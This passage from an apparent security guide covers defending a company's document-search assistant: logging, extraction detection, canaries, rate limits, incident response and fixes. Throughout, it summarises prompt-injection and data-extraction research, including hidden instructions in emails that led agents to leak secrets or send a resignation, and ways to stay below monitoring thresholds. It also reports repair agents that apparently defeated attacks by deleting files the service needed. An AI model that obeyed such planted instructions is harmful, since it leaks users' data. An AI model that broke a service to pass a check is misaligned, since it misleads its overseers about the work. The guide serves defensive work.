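Restricting access can also block legitimate work, a drawback its supporters tend to pass over quickly. Suppose a lawyer at the invented company wants to compare an outside firm's draft contract with the company's private notes on how far it is willing to compromise. Under a strict reading of Willison and Bista's rule, the assistant may not open the notes once it has read the draft. This would prevent a leak, but the assistant couldn't make the comparison. A more practical version would let the assistant read both documents with every outbound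 channel and tool switched off. Hidden text in the draft could still distort the comparison, so the lawyer would have to check it, but the assistant couldn't send the notes anywhere.

I think the stronger case is for limiting access first and adding detectors where their false alarms are tolerable. If a detector fails, the attacker can get everything the assistant can reach, so the extent of that access matters a great deal. For some documents even a small remaining risk may be too much, and David C suggests that a language model may then be the wrong tool. The invented company's files on planned deals are an example, and ten people can find those without an assistant.

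## Watching the live system and responding to leaks

The permission filter can't stop a thief who uses a lawyer's stolen password, so the blue team has to notice the pattern of questions, limit how much the thief can take and clean up afterwards. The team needs good records to do all of this.

### What to log

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists fields that any AI system should record, including the time, the user, the prompt, the answer, the model version, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and a session number. The blue team needs somewhat more detail to reconstruct a leak from a retrieval-augmented assistant.

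| Record | Why the blue team needs it |
| --- | --- |
| User, and the user's groups at that moment | The user may have changed jobs since |
| Question as typed, and every rewritten query | A rewritten query can retrieve a file the user never asked about |
| Identifier, version and permissions of each chunk in the context | Someone may have corrected a wrong label since |
| Answer as sent, and its source if it came from a cache | A cached answer involves no new search |
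| Links, image addresses, created files and tool calls | Data can leave through them without appearing on screen |
| Model version, system instructions and filter settings | A later change may hide the cause |

The blue team has to log the assistant's original answers, because it can't recover a missing one by asking the question again. CoSAI points out that a model generally gives different outputs even for identical input.

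The assistant's own log may also fail to record when data leaves. In ReLeak's file attack, the outgoing request came from a server minutes after the conversation ended. The invented company therefore keeps network logs for the servers it controls and matches them to sessions by time.

### The log as a second store of secrets

If the invented company logged the whole context for each of its 4,000 daily questions, it would store about 10 million tokens of document text a day, as much as the entire index holds. The permission filter doesn't protect the log. The questions can be sensitive too, such as when an employee asks how to report a manager.

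Stored conversations sometimes leak. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reported that an open storage bucket at 302.ai, an AI platform, held more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the 17.6 million files also included business documents. Nobody has confirmed malicious access. Conversations can also leak through a supplier. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a security incident at Fireworks AI that exposed some users' chats with Notion's assistant.

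The invented company logs chunk identifiers and version numbers instead of the chunks' text. An investigator can look up the text in the document store if the store keeps old versions. The company encrypts questions and answers and deletes them after 90 days, but keeps the identifiers for a year. A 30-day limit would not have covered the whole exposure of the grievance file, which had lasted six weeks when the red team found it. Analysts normally see only counts and identifiers. Two people must approve opening a named person's conversation, and the system records their approval.

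### Signals that no single question shows

Detectors that judge each question or answer separately can miss an extraction attack made up of ordinary-looking questions. Xie and colleagues, who developed the CanaryRAG defence, argue that no single interaction reliably shows whether a user is trying to copy the index, and that defenders often notice only after a substantial part of it has been copied. The blue team therefore needs to look at each account's questions together.

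| Signal | Why an attack produces it | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many unrelated topics | The attacker wants new chunks from everywhere | A new employee's first week |
| Unusually wide coverage of the index | Copying a collection means retrieving it | An audit |
| Near-duplicate requests | The same copying instruction accompanies different steering text | A team that shares a question template |
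| Long verbatim answers | The attacker wants the original wording | Someone checking the exact terms of a policy |

An attacker can avoid the last two signals by asking natural questions and accepting paraphrased answers, as in the IKEA attack. Coverage is much harder to disguise, because nobody can copy 5,000 chunks through the assistant without retrieving them. I would build the monitoring around the number of distinct chunks each account retrieves.

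The average employee at the invented company asks two questions a day, or 44 in a month of 22 working days, which retrieve at most 220 chunks. An account that retrieves 200 distinct chunks in one day is therefore worth investigating. A patient attacker could stay below any daily threshold, so the company also keeps 30-day totals. It adds up the coverage of accounts that share a device or network address, in case one attacker is using several accounts.

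### Research on disclosure across a session

Chunk counts don't show which facts somebody has learned. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) uses a finer measure, a running total of the personal details that each answer reveals for the first time in a ten-turn conversation. The experiments concern details that models memorised in training, none of which were in the search index, so the results don't apply to document leaks. A blue team could still use the same count for details that come from the index.

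A running total would help against what *SEAL-Tag* (Xie, Li and Cheng, 2026) calls a mosaic attack, in which someone asks which patients live in one postal area, then which were born in 1980, and compares the two lists. In the paper's system, the model drafts an answer, then fills in a table of the personal details in it. The table records which retrieved passage each detail came from, whether the details together could identify a person, and whether the request looks hostile. A separate program calculates a risk score from the table and allows the answer, masks parts of it or refuses. By design, further evidence of risk can never lower the score.

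Tests of the SEAL-Tag defence on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, used the CopyBreak attack and two simpler kinds of attack. SEAL-Tag cut CopyBreak's success rate from 81.92% to 9.52% and lowered accuracy on a set of ordinary questions only slightly, from 51.26% to 51.07%. The best rival defence cut CopyBreak's success rate to 14.15% but lowered accuracy on the same questions to 28.58%.

These results are good for a check on individual answers, but they are weak evidence that SEAL-Tag can track a session. Xu and colleagues describe it as combining evidence across a series of questions, but the paper describes only an audit of each answer, with no running record of earlier ones. A third of the test set consists of mosaic and similar attacks, but the paper gives no separate success rate for them.

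The reported delay of 18 milliseconds also looks too low. The paper attributes it to generating about 20 extra tokens, but at its own measured speed of 48.2 tokens per second, 20 tokens take about 0.4 seconds. The paper's sample table is also much longer than 20 tokens. A delay of a second or more might still be acceptable, but a company should measure it before buying or building such a system.

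The blue team needs whole conversations with correct labels to measure how well a session detector works. *LeakSealer* (2025) includes such a set, in which a person marked each conversation for leaks from a collection of emails, invoices, prescriptions and other documents. The invented company can make its own set from the red team's extraction runs and a sample of ordinary sessions.

### A hundred alerts for two attacks

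Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 sessions a day, at least two and a half times the invented company's traffic. Two of those sessions are hostile. A detector catches 90% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones.

- True alerts: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- False alerts: 9,998 × 0.01 = about 100

Only about 1.8% of the alerts are true. If an analyst spends 15 minutes on each, the alerts take more than 25 hours of work a day. Analysts who find nothing in 50 cases in a row will probably start closing alerts after a glance, and may then miss a true one.

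For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.018%, or one innocent session in 5,500. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the detector would have to process about 16,600 innocent sessions without a false alarm.

Requiring two signals helps if their errors are unrelated. In that case, a second detector with the same error rates would leave about 1.6 true alerts and 1 false alert. But an auditor who asks about many topics also retrieves many chunks, so the same innocent people tend to trigger both signals.

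Judging accounts instead of sessions also helps. The invented company has 2,000 accounts, so a 1% error rate produces at most 20 false alerts a day. An attacker can't avoid detection just by starting new sessions.

When an account crosses the threshold, the assistant can first ask the user to log in again with a code from their phone. This takes an innocent lawyer perhaps 20 seconds but locks out a thief who has only the password. Analysts look first at accounts that fail this check, then at accounts that pass, starting with the highest chunk counts. They can't skip the second group, because a dishonest employee would pass easily.

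### Canary documents as live alarms

The canary documents from the permission test can stay in the index as alarms, and they produce few false alerts if the blue team chooses the trigger carefully. An HR officer may retrieve an HR canary through an ordinary question, so that alone should not raise an alert. The system should raise one if an HR canary enters the model's context for a warehouse employee's question, which means the filter has failed, or if a canary's string appears in an outgoing web request, which means data is leaving.

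A thief using a lawyer's account could read legal canaries without triggering either alarm. To catch this, the company adds canaries on subjects nobody has a reason to ask about, such as boiler inspections at a site that doesn't exist. An analyst looks into any account that retrieves two of them. If these canaries make up 1% of the chunks an account can reach, and an attack retrieves 200 chunks a day roughly at random, the chance of retrieving at least two is about 60% on the first day and 91% by the end of the second.

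Making 1% of this index fake would take 200 chunks, which somebody has to write and keep plausible. Some will turn up in real answers, even if their subjects are odd. The company could start with 0.1%, but then the chance of two hits by the end of the second day would be only about 6%.

CanaryRAG inserts random strings into real chunks just before the model reads them, so it doesn't need fake documents. If a string appears in the answer, the system stops before showing that part to the user. The system also sends a parallel request for the model to produce the string. If the model fails to do so, this suggests that an attacker has told it to suppress the string. The method catches copying from any chunk, but it requires a second model run per question. Like a strict output filter, it might also block legitimate requests for exact wording.

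### Rate limits as a bound on loss

A rate limit slows copying even if every detector fails. If the invented company allows 40 questions per account per day, at five chunks each, one account can expose at most 200 chunks a day, or 1% of the index. Copying all 20,000 chunks would take that account at least 4,000 questions, spread over at least 100 days. Without a limit, a script that asks a question every ten seconds could send 4,000 questions in about 11 hours.

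The maximum loss is the daily limit multiplied by the number of compromised accounts and the number of days before someone stops them. Three stolen passwords used for four days could expose up to 2,400 chunks, or 12% of the index. Detecting and stopping the attack in half the time reduces the maximum loss as much as halving the daily limit.

Code should count chunks as well as questions. If an upgrade raised the number of chunks per question from five to 15, the same 40 questions would expose 600 chunks instead of 200. A monthly cap is useful too, since even 200 chunks a day adds up to 4,400 over 22 working days. The average employee would never notice a cap of 1,000 distinct chunks a month, but a lawyer preparing for a trial might reach it in a week. The company lets a manager raise the cap for a stated period.

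Rate limits do nothing for a single valuable document. The tester needed only one question to get the grievance settlements.

### Responding to a leak

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security staff without deep knowledge of generative AI. CoSAI describes each stage of the response and recommends quarterly practice discussions. The order of the steps matters, as the following hypothetical incident illustrates.

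One morning, the invented company logs an outgoing request that contains the reference number of a legal canary. Ten days earlier, a developer had approved a web-preview service for use in answers without noticing that it forwards requests to other sites.

1. Cut the channel. The analyst on duty removes the preview service from the approved list and switches off outside links in answers. Staff can still use the assistant. The analyst doesn't need anyone's permission, because the company settled in advance who may disable what. If the cause were a stolen password, the analyst would suspend the account and end its sessions; for a mislabelled file, they would block the file from search results.

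2. Preserve the logs. The blue team stops the automatic deletion of logs and copies them, along with the index, the caches and the assistant's saved memory. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment. Jungco (2026), in *Public AI App Data Exposure*, also puts evidence before containment, in advice on staff who share company data with public AI apps. But removing an address from a list destroys no evidence, and waiting could allow another leak. Deleting chunks or resetting memory does destroy evidence, so those steps wait for the copies.

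3. Find the affected chunks and users. The canary led to one session, whose context included a hostile email. Searching for that email's chunk identifier turns up 150 questions from six lawyers. Nine of the answers triggered outgoing requests. The first eight contained real contract text and no canary, so no alarm sounded. The nine addresses show what left the company, and the other chunks in the 150 contexts show what might have. A language model could speed up the search, but it would also read the hostile email. CoSAI warns that AI analysis tools can become targets themselves and suggests running them in isolation.

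4. Remove or relabel the content. The blue team deletes the email from the mailbox and the index, including forwarded copies, and rebuilds the index so that no deleted embeddings remain. It clears cached answers based on the email and any saved memory from the 150 conversations, since an instruction stored there would survive the email's deletion. For a mislabelled file, the team would correct the label at the source first, or the next indexing run would bring the error back. It then repeats some of the lawyers' questions to check that the email no longer appears.

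5. Notify. Two of the nine requests contained the names of people in a dispute. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives a company 72 hours after it becomes aware of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The legal department therefore starts work while step 3 is still under way and reports confirmed and possible exposure separately. All 50 US states have their own notification laws, and CoSAI advises getting legal counsel. The company's contracts may also require it to tell the suppliers whose terms leaked.

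6. Pass the case to the red team. The blue team hands over the email, the session records and the settings in force at the time. The red team reproduces the attack on the copy of the assistant, then tries different wording and other approved sites. Outside links stay off until those attempts fail.

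## Turning findings into lasting fixes

When the red team reported the exposed grievance file, the blue team removed it from the index. That ended the leak, but the software that had dropped the file's label was still running and could drop labels from other files. A lasting fix has to remove the cause, and somebody has to keep checking that it hasn't come back.

### The repair procedure

The invented company deals with every confirmed finding in the same order:

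1. Reproduce the leak and count how often it happens.
2. Trace it to the first stage that failed.
3. Choose a fix at that stage.
4. Search for the same fault elsewhere.
5. Add a regression test, which is a past attack that the team reruns after every change, and an alert.
6. Retest with new variants of the attack and with ordinary questions.
7. Record the remaining risk and who owns it.

Teams may be tempted to skip the second step because the fault usually shows up in the model's answer and changing the model's instructions takes only minutes.

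### One leak, two fixes

All the figures in this example are invented. The company's testers work on the copy of the assistant and use a fictitious settlement file. They move the file to a new folder, as the HR officer did, and ask the original question from a warehouse account in 20 separate conversations. The assistant reveals a settlement in nine of them and describes the grievance procedure in general terms in the other 11. A tester who asked only once would have had a 55% chance of missing the leak and might have closed the case.

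The blue team then follows the file through the six stages.

| Stage | What the team finds | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | The file still has its HR label | Worked |
| Ingestion | The software treated the moved file as new and did not copy the label | First failure |
| Retrieval | The filter let the unlabelled chunks through as general | Unsafe default |
| Context | The file is present in all 20 conversations | Result of the earlier faults |
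| Generation | The model reveals a settlement in 9 of 20 answers | Result of the earlier faults |
| Display | The answer appears as usual | Worked |

A developer first adds a system instruction not to discuss individual grievances. The leak now appears in one of 20 answers, a drop too large to be plausibly due to chance. But the system still puts the file in the context every time. If the true rate is 5% and 50 employees each ask once, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of them learns about a settlement.

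The second fix changes the ingestion software. It now reads the label again whenever a file moves, and rejects any file without one.

| | Before | New instruction | Labels restored, unlabelled files rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that reveal a settlement | 9 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Contexts that contain the file | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| HR officer's questions answered correctly | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

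No leaks in 20 answers would be weak evidence by itself, because the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is 14%. The empty contexts are better evidence, because code now keeps the file out of the context however someone words the question. The company removes the new instruction, which was stopping HR officers from doing their jobs.

The next step is to look for the same fault elsewhere. When the repaired software reads the document store again, it restores the labels of 2,688 of the 3,000 other unlabelled chunks the blue team counted. The remaining 312 have no label at the source either, so the software rejects them. They make up 1.6% of the index, a loss that staff can tolerate for a week while the departments label the files, two of which turn out to be pay reviews.

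myctrl.tools' *RV — Respond to Vulnerabilities*, a copy of NIST's task list for software makers, includes this kind of search. It advises them to remove a whole class of flaw without waiting for outside reports. SAFECode, an industry group for software security, adds a practical reason for doing this early: once a flaw is public, other researchers start looking for similar ones.

For the regression test, a script moves an HR canary between two folders every night, asks about it from the warehouse account and checks whether it appears in the context. The team first runs the script against the old ingestion software to confirm that the test fails when the fault is present. The alert goes off if any unlabelled chunk enters the index. A second alert reports a sudden rise in rejected files, which could mean that staff are losing documents they need.

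A tester who had no part in the repair then tries 12 other ways to make a file lose its label, such as renaming it, converting it to a PDF or restoring it from a backup. Eleven do no harm, but when the tester moves an HR file into a general folder, the document store replaces its label with "general". The new rule can't catch this because the file still has a label, even though it's the wrong one. The tester also asks 200 ordinary questions, and the assistant answers as many correctly as it did before the repair.

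The company accepts the wrong-label risk for now and records that decision. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft framework for secure software development, recommends recording the response to each risk and the reasons for any exception, then reviewing the exceptions periodically. The entry names the head of HR as owner, because HR decides where its files go and a risk assigned to "the security team" would probably get less attention. It requires that the index be compared with HR's own list of files every week, and that the risk be reviewed within three months.

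### Gemini and the danger of old attacks

If the company had blocked only the tester's question, the regression test would have passed every night, but an employee who asked in different words would still have received the file.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind measured this problem while training its Gemini models to resist such attacks. The researchers put an invented secret, such as a passport number, into each test conversation. The user then asked for a summary of an email or a calendar event that contained hidden instructions. An attack counted as successful if Gemini called a function that would pass the secret to the attacker. The researchers assumed that the hostile text had already reached Gemini's context, and they tested without the safeguards that surround Gemini in Google's products.

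Three programs generated the hostile text. Each produced a version, tested it on a batch of conversations and used the results to improve it. Actor Critic and TAP produced natural language, while Beam Search produced random-looking tokens. An effective attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to develop.

Google then generated thousands of successful attacks and paired them with responses in which the model ignored the hidden instructions and did what the user had asked. It used these pairs to train Gemini 2.5. The training data included attacks through the email function but none through the calendar function, so the calendar tests show whether the lesson carried over to an unfamiliar tool. These are the success rates for stealing a passport number, with each attack adapted to the model it faced:

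| Function | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%. Gemini 2.5 also matched other leading models on a public leaderboard, so the training did no obvious harm to its general ability. But nearly all the protection against TAP disappeared when the attack came through the calendar.

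Before running these tests, Shi and colleagues had tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there. The gap between 18% and 94.6% is too wide to ignore, though it doesn't measure the error exactly because the two figures come from different sets of prompts.

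Google's experience is typical. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) got past 12 published defences by adapting its attacks, with success rates above 90% for most of them.

Gemini 2.5 has since had successors, so we can infer little about current models from its percentages, but the lesson for repairs still applies. Teams can rerun old attacks to check whether a known flaw has returned, but they need new attacks to find out whether a fix covers more than the attack that prompted it.

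### Repairs that break the service

A fix can also block an attack by preventing the assistant from doing its work. A team that checks only whether the attack fails will count this as a success.

In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often it happens when AI agents make the repairs. In their framework, a red agent attacks a system and reports what worked, a blue agent repairs the system, and the red agent attacks the repaired version. Neither agent's model is trained, and only the system changes from round to round.

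The first experiment used ten known flaws in a web application for managing a pharmacy. The red agent reported the file, the faulty code and the cause of each flaw it exploited. The blue agent then changed the code, restarted the application and checked that it still worked. The researchers calculated two rates:

apparent repair rate = cases where the attack fails / all cases

true repair rate = cases where the attack fails and the service still works / all cases

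The share of repairs that broke the service reached 60% in a comparison system whose agents cooperated without an attacker. In some cases, an agent may have defeated the attack by deleting a file that the application needed. In RvB, where the blue agent received the red agent's reports, no repairs broke the service in any round, and the true repair rate reached 90% by the fifth. RvB also used 18% fewer tokens than the comparison system, apparently because the reports guided the blue agent's search.

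The second experiment tested a guardrail, a set of rules for blocking requests that would make a small chatbot give harmful answers. Over four rounds, the share of attacks it stopped rose from 0% to 45%, and the average number of attempts the attacker needed per success rose from 1.5 to 11.09. After each round, the researchers reran earlier attacks and tried three harmless questions for every harmful one. The newer rules stopped more of the old attacks and seldom blocked harmless questions. The most expensive round cost $4.31.

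The 90% result is nine of ten flaws in one application, which is a small sample. In the guardrail experiment, more than half of the attacks still succeeded in the last round. Neither experiment involved a document index, so their percentages are no basis for predicting how well such a loop would protect one. Code flaws may also be easier to fix than guardrail failures, because a patch can remove the cause, whereas a guardrail has to recognise each new wording.

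The most useful finding for the invented company is that precise reports seem to prevent overly broad fixes. If its red team reports only that "the assistant reveals grievances", a developer may well make the assistant refuse every question about grievances. If the red team names the file and shows the missing label, the developer can make a much narrower fix.

### Later changes and when to test again

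A sound fix can be undone months later if someone restores the index from a backup made before the repair, or if a new developer removes the rule against unlabelled files because it seems to cause complaints. NIST's draft recommends protection against unauthorised returns to vulnerable software versions. The same protection should cover the index and the filter settings, since restoring an old copy of either can bring back a leak without any change to the code.

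A fault can also return by a slightly different path, as Copilot's did when researchers again used Bing to carry data out. The invented company therefore runs its regression tests after every change and adds further tests when one of these events occurs:

| Event | What may have changed | What to test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model or model version | How readily the assistant copies text or obeys hidden instructions | Extraction, obedience and ordinary questions |
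| New or changed query rewriter | Which searches run, and how much of the index they reach | Permissions on every rewritten query, then coverage |
| New connector, the software that gathers files from a source | Whether labels and access lists arrive with the text | Canaries sent through that source, and a count of unlabelled chunks |
| New permission scheme | Who should be able to read what | The full permission test, after HR and legal revise the expected results |
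| Newly published attack | What attackers know how to do | The attack itself, adapted to this assistant |

A new model needs testing even if its supplier calls it safer, because the same extraction attack can get much more text out of one model than another. Shi and colleagues found that successive Gemini versions became more capable without a matching rise in resistance to indirect prompt injection, and that some versions that followed instructions better were easier to attack.

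The permission scheme is the easiest item on the list to test badly. If HR officers lose access to settlement agreements under the new scheme but the test isn't updated, it will fail a filter that correctly withholds the agreements and pass one that wrongly shows them.

Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a consultancy's summary of a European standard, says organisations should treat major updates as significant changes and reassess their security measures. People can disagree about which updates are "major". A one-line change to a connector can remove thousands of labels, so the invented company decides whether to reassess based on which part has changed, however small the change. The permission test takes less than two hours, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend to avoid that disagreement.

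A supplier may update a hosted model without announcing it, or employees may gradually fill a shared folder with files that don't belong there. To catch such changes, the company asks 20 canary questions every day and repeats the full set of tests every three months.

### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser agent

Large AI companies have automated much of this cycle. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company did this for a browser with a built-in agent that could read pages, click and type for the user.

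OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacker drafts a hidden instruction and sends it to a simulator, which returns the reasoning and actions the agent would produce. The reasoning helps the attacker see why an attempt failed, and it revises the attack several times before submitting a final version. Outsiders don't see the agent's reasoning, and OpenAI hopes this advantage will help it find attacks before they do.

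In one demonstration, the attacker placed a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Some attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that human testers had not found.

OpenAI then trained the agent against the successful attacks and sent the updated model to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to improve monitoring, the model's safety instructions and other safeguards around it. If the company sees attackers using a new technique, it can put that technique through the same process.

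The post gives no success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't tell how much safer Atlas became. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and hoped instead to make attacks harder and more expensive.

Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido argued in an interview that this kind of testing catches obvious failures but leaves the underlying problem in place until AI systems have clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they follow (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). Six months later, the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including Atlas, to bypass their guardrails (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). LayerX's success doesn't show that the loop achieved nothing, because nobody knows how many attacks it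 had prevented. OpenAI has since retired Atlas for other reasons, setting 9 August 2026 as its last day and moving the agent's functions into ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*).

The method continued beyond the browser. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a later version in which an attacker trained alongside a group of defending models. The attacker was rewarded for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them while still finishing the user's task. Without the task requirement, a defender could have succeeded by refusing to do anything. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

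That is an impressive result against a very strong attacker, but the model had trained on that attacker's methods. Gemini 2.5 was likewise much safer against familiar attacks than against new ones. A better test would use an equally strong attacker from a different developer.

### What carries over without retraining

The invented company buys its model from a supplier and can't retrain it. It benefits from work like OpenAI's when it installs a new version, but it can't train the model to resist an attack its own red team found last week.

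However, much of the cycle doesn't depend on retraining. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* how Google handles new attacks on its office software. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether they already know about it, classify it and assign it to an owner. A program then generates variants. Google keeps some of these out of the training data so that it can test a new defence on unseen examples. It also runs the whole application with and without the defence to isolate the defence's effect.

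In urgent cases, Google can change a setting before it retrains anything. It can require the user to confirm an action, remove suspicious web addresses or restrict which tools the model may use in sequence. Gavish doesn't say how many attacks these measures stop, so the post is more useful as a description of a sensible procedure than as evidence that it works.

The invented company can copy most of this on a small scale. It could use a language model on its own servers to write 200 variants of the hostile email that reached its lawyers. Developers would see 100 while working on the repair, and the red team would keep the other 100 for the retest. The company can also copy OpenAI's best advantage by giving its testers the blue team's logs, which show where each attempt failed.

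System instructions are also worth improving as an extra layer of defence. In the Gemini tests, the researchers followed the retrieved text with a warning not to expose private information. TAP's success rate through the calendar fell from 100% to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and from 94.6% to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. In this scenario, the short warning lowered the success rate far more than the retraining did. Its position seems to have mattered a great deal, because a description of such attacks placed before the retrieved text had little effect.

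The warning gets in the way when a user wants the assistant to send private information to someone they trust. Shi and colleagues suspect that it was unusually well suited to their tests, in which an attack needed only one function call. The warning also wouldn't fix the grievance file's missing label.

The company should look first for lasting fixes in the code around the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups against an attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter that checked the answers in application code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence for checking answers in code when the secrets are known in advance, as they were in this experiment. An assistant can reword the facts in an HR collection,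 so correct labels are still the better fix there.

### Measuring progress

The number of open findings is a poor measure of success because it falls when testers stop looking. The invented company uses five other measures, but someone could improve each of them without making the assistant safer.

| Measure | How to game it | Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to repair, from the first report to a successful retest | Close the case after a quick change to the system instructions | The red team decides when a case is closed |
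| Recurrence rate, the share of closed findings that return within a year | Register a returning fault as a new one | Compare causes as well as symptoms |
| Share of findings that the blue team saw first | Report many trivial findings, or give the red team less time | Count only serious findings and keep the red team's hours constant |
| Effort needed for a leak, in questions or hours of testing | Use weak testers or repeat old attacks | Bring in new testers and require adaptive attacks |
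| Share of ordinary questions answered correctly | Choose easy questions | Draw them at random from the logs, with names removed |

Time to repair needs the most care. The new system instruction would have closed the grievance case in an afternoon, while the real repair took nine days, so rewarding speed will encourage people to add instructions instead of making real repairs. Averages can also mislead. If nine repairs take two days each and one takes 200, the median is two days and the mean is about 22. The company reports the median and lists every serious case still open after 30 days. It also records how long each leak existed before anyone reported it, because even a fast repair may come after a file has been exposed for six weeks.

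The share of findings that the blue team saw first reflects how well monitoring works, but it also rises when the red team does less testing. Suppose the company has 20 serious findings in a year and the blue team saw eight of them first, or 40%. If the red team had done half as much testing and found six problems instead of 12, the blue team's share would have been 57% (8 of 14) with no better monitoring.

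Among 20 closed cases, one more or one fewer recurrence changes the rate by five percentage points. A change that small could be due to chance, so the company compares whole years and reads the individual cases before drawing conclusions from it.
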